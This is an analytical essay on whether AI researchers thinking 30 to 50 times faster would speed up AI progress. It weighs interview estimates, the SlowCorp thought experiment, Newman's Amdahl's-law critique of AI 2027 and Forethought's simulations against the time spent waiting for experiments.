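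| Explanation | Expected pattern in the records | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for experiments | Jobs in the queue or running take up a growing share of the cycle | Shorter queues and runs |
| Human review | Finished code and results wait for someone to read them | More reviewers or automated review |
| Unreliable agents | Many runs for each usable result | Better checks before a run |
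| Poor choices | More valid results, but few that change the next model | Better selection of experiments |
| Measurement error | Independent estimates of the gains differ from the laboratory's own | Outside evaluation |

Several of these could be true at once, so the laboratory should also change one thing at a time in randomly chosen projects. In the running example at s = 10, halving the two-day turnaround shortens the cycle by 43%, while doubling thinking speed shortens it by 7%. But if a day and a half of the turnaround is waiting for a person's approval, halving only the run time shortens the cycle by just 11%.

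Comparing different kinds of research would be cheaper. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty suggest that pretraining is relatively hard for agents to improve, arguably because feedback is slow and it is expensive to tell whether a change will work at scale. Agents may do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can test ideas cheaply. If waiting is the main obstacle, AI should have sped up work on prompts much more than work on pretraining. But the two also require different amounts of judgement, so a fairer test would compare pretraining projects of similar difficulty whose runs differ in length.

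## Estimates for a laboratory at 30 to 50 times human speed

No existing laboratory has researchers who think 30 or 50 times faster than people, so estimates of how fast one would make progress come from interviews, thought experiments and simple economic models. They range from 1.5 to several hundred times the present pace. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions, often unstated, about how long experiments take.

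### Five researchers' guesses

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current and former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine their company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies. Each copy would have the employee's skills and think 30 times faster, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. The copies would run on their own chips, taking none from experiments, and the compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. Forethought published the answers a year later.

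| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Speedup of AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | No figure | 3 to 10 |

Forethought sums up the last column as 2 to 20 times and adds that the researchers were very unsure. Most of them named experiment runtime as the main limit.

In the running example, thinking 30 times faster with the same two-day run gives a speedup of 2.4, near the bottom of that range. However many copies share the thinking, a tenfold speedup is possible only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the original project, or if the experiments become shorter or fewer. Researcher 3 thought that an eight-month project would have taken three or four weeks, and perhaps only two to seven days. Even with no waiting, eight months of thinking takes eight days at 30 times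 human speed, so finishing in two to seven days also requires the copies to divide the work or to gain from working through the night.

Interviewees who gave low estimates mostly cited hardware. One said jobs were already queueing for compute, so more thinking would not bring an enormous speedup. Another argument was that laboratories already use their GPUs efficiently, especially for large runs, and would gain little from setting priorities better. One researcher expected the easy improvements to run out, after which better algorithms would help less and less without more compute.

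The high estimates depended on the company changing what it does. One interviewee suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, and that researchers with more time to think would pick more of them. Others pointed to work that needs little compute. Small experiments take longer to code than to run, and fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, uses only a small fraction of a company's compute. One researcher would put most of the copies in large teams to work on hard problems, then train the next model to imitate the teams' output. That plan replaces many experiments with thinking, but the company would still have to wait for the next model to train.

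The five researchers disagreed widely on some points. Researcher 5 thought that better allocation of people and chips would speed up a project by 5%, while researcher 3 thought it would do so by a factor of 10 to 100. Researcher 3's separate guesses for avoiding bugs, designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales and allocating resources better multiply to a speedup of at least 400, but the same researcher put the overall speedup at 20. Either these gains overlap a great deal or something else limits them.

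Researcher 4 expected three years of ordinary progress to take less than four months, a speedup of 10, but expected ten years of progress to take three or four years. A drop like this makes sense if progress depends on growing compute, because a company that tries to do ten years' work in one year gets only one year's worth of new chips. Researchers 1 and 5 instead gave higher speedups for longer periods. One possible reason, which an interviewee mentioned, is that a discovery as important as the transformer may be three to ten years away at the present pace, and abundant labour could make it happen sooner.

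Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional contacts. Forethought considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The answers are also two and a half years old and predate today's reasoning models, which laboratories train largely by reinforcement learning. Faster text generation also shortens this kind of training, so some of the runtime that the researchers treated as fixed may not be fixed.

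### Twenty-five later interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a larger set of interviews, held in August and September 2025. Twenty-five of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part. Eleven of them worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers did not ask them to estimate a speedup.

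Participants raised compute as a limit on automated research in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that bigger data centres would solve, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. The count of 11 does not separate concerns about the length of runs from concerns about the number of chips.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI systems to find having ideas harder. Two of them thought ideas are easy to generate but hard to judge. If they are right, waiting for experiments will matter more, because a researcher who can't judge an idea in advance has to test it.

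Participants in ten interviews described a choice between using scarce compute for research and selling access to models. One argued that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Forethought's scenario left out this kind of trade-off by giving the copies their own chips, so its speedups are somewhat too high for a real company.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues attribute this partly to culture, because companies attract believers and have investors to impress, while academics can damage their reputations by discussing an intelligence explosion. The sample was not random and one author developed the categories, so the counts are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

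### Three imaginary corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland start from the opposite question of how much a laboratory would lose if its researchers were slower. They compare three companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
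| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | Median of today's leading companies | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The working times stand for thinking speed. AutomatedCorp represents a real laboratory whose researchers think at 50 times human speed, and so do 50 years' worth of thinking in one calendar year. SlowCorp represents a laboratory whose researchers do only a week's worth in that year.

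Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. He argues from symmetry, because it would be a coincidence if the gains stopped just at human speed. His estimates quantify the second intuition about the wait.

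The staff increases are deliberately uneven, to allow for diminishing returns. Staff grows fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland raise the fivefold increase to the power 0.7, which gives 3.1. They discount the fiftyfold increase more heavily, which gives a similar figure of 3.2.

The estimate of 20 therefore assumes more and better researchers as well as faster ones. Kwa borrowed a rule from Greenblatt, in which research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55, that gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. By that rule, thinking 50 times faster would make research 8.6 times as fast, which is below even the lower figure of 10, and the larger staff would raise that to 16.

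### Waiting in the three corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore one difference between the companies, the time available for a training run. Taken literally, the comparison would let AutomatedCorp use 5 of its 50 years for a run on 50,000 chips. The real laboratory has only a year, so it would have to finish that run in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, and it may not be possible to split the run across that many. SlowCorp has the opposite problem, because a normal pretraining run takes longer than the one week it has.

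This correction to the analogy is fair, but it concerns what limits a fast researcher. In the online discussion of the essay, Greenblatt suggested applying it by having SlowCorp's chips run any sequence of steps 50 times faster than normal chips, and AutomatedCorp's 50 times slower. The table applies this to the running example, measuring time as each company's researchers experience it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
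|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking per cycle | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Experiment turnaround | 58 minutes | 2 days | 100 days |
| Length of cycle | 3.04 days | 5 days | 103 days |
| Cycles in the time available | 2.3 | 73 | 177 |

NormalCorp completes about 32 times as many cycles as SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp completes only 2.4 times as many as NormalCorp. Slowing researchers down therefore reduces the number of cycles by a much larger factor here than speeding them up increases it. This difference doesn't require a coincidence, because SlowCorp's researchers almost never wait for an experiment, while AutomatedCorp's spend 97% of each cycle waiting.

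The essay considers a similar objection with the example of a farm. With a hundredth of the water, a farmer would harvest much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly raise the harvest. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is like this. The compute used for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, so he sees no narrow range in which labour and compute are in balance. He adds that companies can't hire employees who think much faster, so they have never been able to adjust thinking speed to the best level.

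He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have similar computers. They could carry out the same thought experiment, and faster thinking would help them enormously. He argues that we should expect a similar gain unless we can tell our position from theirs.

One way to tell would be to measure the share of each cycle spent waiting. In the running example, the aliens would think for 150 days and wait for 2, so they would spend about 1% of their time waiting, compared with 40% for people. The queues that Forethought's interviewee described suggest that human laboratories spend well over 1% of their time waiting.

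But the aliens would probably run experiments for longer than two days. With 150 days to prepare each one, they might as well let it run for 100 days and learn more from it, and then they too would spend 40% of their time waiting. People may likewise have settled on two-day runs partly because they need three days to think about the next one. Much faster researchers would then choose shorter runs, and the figure of 2.4 would be too low.

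The symmetry argument therefore depends on how easily a laboratory can substitute thinking for experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and the weights used earlier, thinking 50 times slower or faster changes the pace of research by the same factor, 10.5. The thought experiment relies on readers' intuition about slow companies and on the assumption that the same substitution works in the other direction, so it does not show that the elasticity is 1.

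### Equal time and time to adapt

One commenter on the essay rewrote the comparison so that every company has 50 years and 200,000 chips. SlowCorp's researchers work one four-hour session a year, NormalCorp's work full-time for one month a year, and AutomatedCorp's never stop. The commenter thought this SlowCorp would achieve much more than the original one, though still far less than AutomatedCorp. The commenter considered this version the closer analogy because ten times as many chips don't usually make a run ten times faster. If SlowCorp loses less by being slow, the symmetry argument gives a lower estimate for AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt replied that readers should already be ignoring such differences. The commenter agreed, but couldn't ignore them when imagining a company with only one week.

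Another commenter asked what SlowCorp's researchers would do with 625,000 chips each. Current methods suit the current mix of people and compute, and no company could change them overnight. If researchers had always been as slow as SlowCorp's, laboratories would have learned to spread a pretraining run over enough chips to finish it in a day, and would have automated far more of the search for good settings. The commenter expected a company in that world to be slower than today's laboratories but could not say by how much. It would certainly do better than a company suddenly put in SlowCorp's position, so intuitions about the sudden change exaggerate how much progress would be lost.

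The same objection applies to AutomatedCorp, which would start with methods designed for slow and scarce researchers. Compute grew gradually in the 12 years after AlexNet, taking about three years to increase 50-fold at the average rate, so that period is not much of a guide to how quickly AutomatedCorp could adapt. Fast AI researchers might adapt sooner, as Davidson expects, but they would still have to test their new methods.

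A third commenter worried that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt answered that the number of AI researchers contributes much less to his estimate than their speed does. Even with a harsh penalty for parallel work, having 50 times as many researchers is worth about as much as thinking five times faster, and his AI researchers also think 50 times faster. But this means his estimate depends mostly on speed, and waiting for experiments reduces that advantage the most.

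### Newman's objection to *AI 2027*

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecast much larger speedups. It estimated how long people would need to get from one level of AI ability to the next by improving software alone, then divided that time by the speedup from AI researchers. The last column of the table assumes the speedup stays constant until the next level, so its times are somewhat too long.

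| Starting level | Time people would need to reach the next level | Speedup at the start | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

At the final level, artificial superintelligence, the speedup is 2,000.

Newman, a blogger who expects slower progress, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups are possible only if almost every part of the work gets faster. Besides running experiments, laboratories collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of this will be harder to automate than the rest. In his example, a process has 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI fails to speed up ten of them, progress can be at most 100 times faster.

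The forecasters had partly anticipated this. They argued that an AI system with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of progress, even if researchers still spent half their time running experiments at the old speed. Newman replied that research has many parts and that its pace is not simply the product of two of them. He also expected good judgement about experiments to arrive well after the ability to code them.

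In the discussion below Newman's essay, Greenblatt pointed out that the forecast defines each level by the AI system's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher can do everything the best human researcher does, at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the numbers. Even if it is only as good as a person at Newman's ten activities, it does them 30 times faster, which raises Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, where he would expect enough copies of the best mathematicians, running at 1,000 times human speed, to make progress more than 1,000 times faster. He thought any argument for a lower limit has to be about compute, because the AI system's own skills can no longer be the bottleneck.

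Newman accepted most of this in a follow-up. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, not a system that can do everything needed to build a better model. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI systems had reached each level, though he thought he might now expect them to take longer to reach it. He still found the largest speedups hard to believe. A laboratory would have to achieve them with roughly the same compute, real-world data and human experts as before, and even very small obstacles would matter at 2,000 times the normal pace.

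Experiment turnaround is one of those obstacles. At 25 times the normal pace, a laboratory would make almost a year of ordinary progress during a two-week run. At 250 times, it would make 16 months of progress during the two-day run in the example, and at 2,000 times, 11 years. It could not keep up such a pace if each advance had to wait for a run like that. Its experiments would have to take minutes, or its researchers would have to predict most results without running the experiments.

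One participant in the discussion expected researchers to choose methods that fit the time they have. People built aircraft far heavier than any bird without waiting millions of years for evolution, because they used only methods that work within a human lifetime. An AI system that thinks fast enough might likewise reject any technique that needs months of experiments, and make its discoveries by training very small models. Newman doubted that quick progress on algorithms would be enough, since researchers might learn from small models how to improve some abilities but not others. Another participant pointed out that technicians have to replace failed chips and cables by hand, so repairs can hold up a run even if an AI system diagnoses the fault in seconds.

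Greenblatt thinks the speedups in *AI 2027* are too high, but he also thinks people would need less time between levels than the forecast assumes. On balance, he expects somewhat slower progress than the forecast does, with a substantial chance that it will be much slower.

The forecasters did allow for scarce compute. They asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a tenth of their present compute, and the researchers estimated about 40% less. This suggests that research speed grows with compute to the power of only 0.22, so labour could still contribute a lot. But a researcher with a tenth of the chips can run fewer or smaller experiments without waiting longer for each, so the estimate is weak evidence of what happens when researchers think faster but wait just as long for their experiments.

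### Forethought's simulations

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) compares several methods to estimate how much faster software would improve in the scenario from the interviews, where 30 copies of each researcher work at 30 times human speed. Software here means every source of AI progress except additional compute.

| Method | Speedup of software progress |
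|---|---|
| Interviews, asking about progress as a whole | 10 |
| Interviews, adding up separate sources of speed | 28 |
| Survey about working with less compute | 21 |
| *AI 2027*'s analysis of separate gains | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman AI researcher |
| Simple economic model | 15 |

The interview answers typically put overall progress at 5 times its usual rate. Forethought doubles this to 10 for software because it attributes half of recent progress to software. In the interviews, however, compute kept growing at its usual rate and would still have contributed half of the usual progress, so software would have to improve only 9 times as fast. The figure of 28 is less reliable because it is based on separate guesses like those of researcher 3, which were far too large to fit that researcher's own total. The figure of 417 shows how unstable this approach is. The *AI 2027*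 forecast itself used 25 for the same level of ability.

The economic model is the most informative because it separates the speed of researchers from their number. It assumes that progress depends equally on labour and compute, each raised to the power 0.5, and that compute stays fixed. Thinking 30 times faster therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 30 to the power 0.5, or 5.5. Employing 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only a further 2.8, after a discount for parallel work. Together, the two changes multiply the pace by 15.

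The estimate for speed alone is therefore 5.5, compared with 2.4 for the running example. The economic model does not include experiments that researchers must wait for. It also assumes an elasticity of 1, which rules out a ceiling, and Forethought calls this assumption important.

The paper's final range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8. This is lower than most of the methods' estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives. The bottom of the range is close to what the cycle formula gives for fixed two-day experiments. The top would require much better experiments, or many that take hardly any time.

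In the simulations, better software then provides more AI labour, which improves the software further, while improvements get harder to find and the software eventually approaches a limit. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers, but estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years. Three years of progress here means six years of software progress, because software has to make up for the compute that is not being added.

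Halving the initial speedup makes everything in the simulation take twice as long. If the true value were 2.4 instead of 8, developments that take one year in the median simulation would take three years and four months.

One version of the simulation models turnaround time directly, but only for the runs that train each new generation of AI researchers. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training has to take half as long to avoid becoming a bottleneck. The laboratory halves the training time by using one doubling of software efficiency to shorten the run instead of improving the model. For example, if software has to double five times in the main version before the pace of progress doubles, it has to double six times in this one.

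This changes the results by only a percentage point or two. The extra doubling slightly slows the acceleration, but when progress later slows, the laboratory can lengthen its runs again and put the savings back into better models.

The simulation sets no minimum length for a training run. A three-month run would have to shrink to 11 days after the pace had doubled three times, and to less than a day and a half after six doublings. Small models already train in less time than that. To train the largest models that quickly, the laboratory would have to spread the run over more and more chips or use much less computation.
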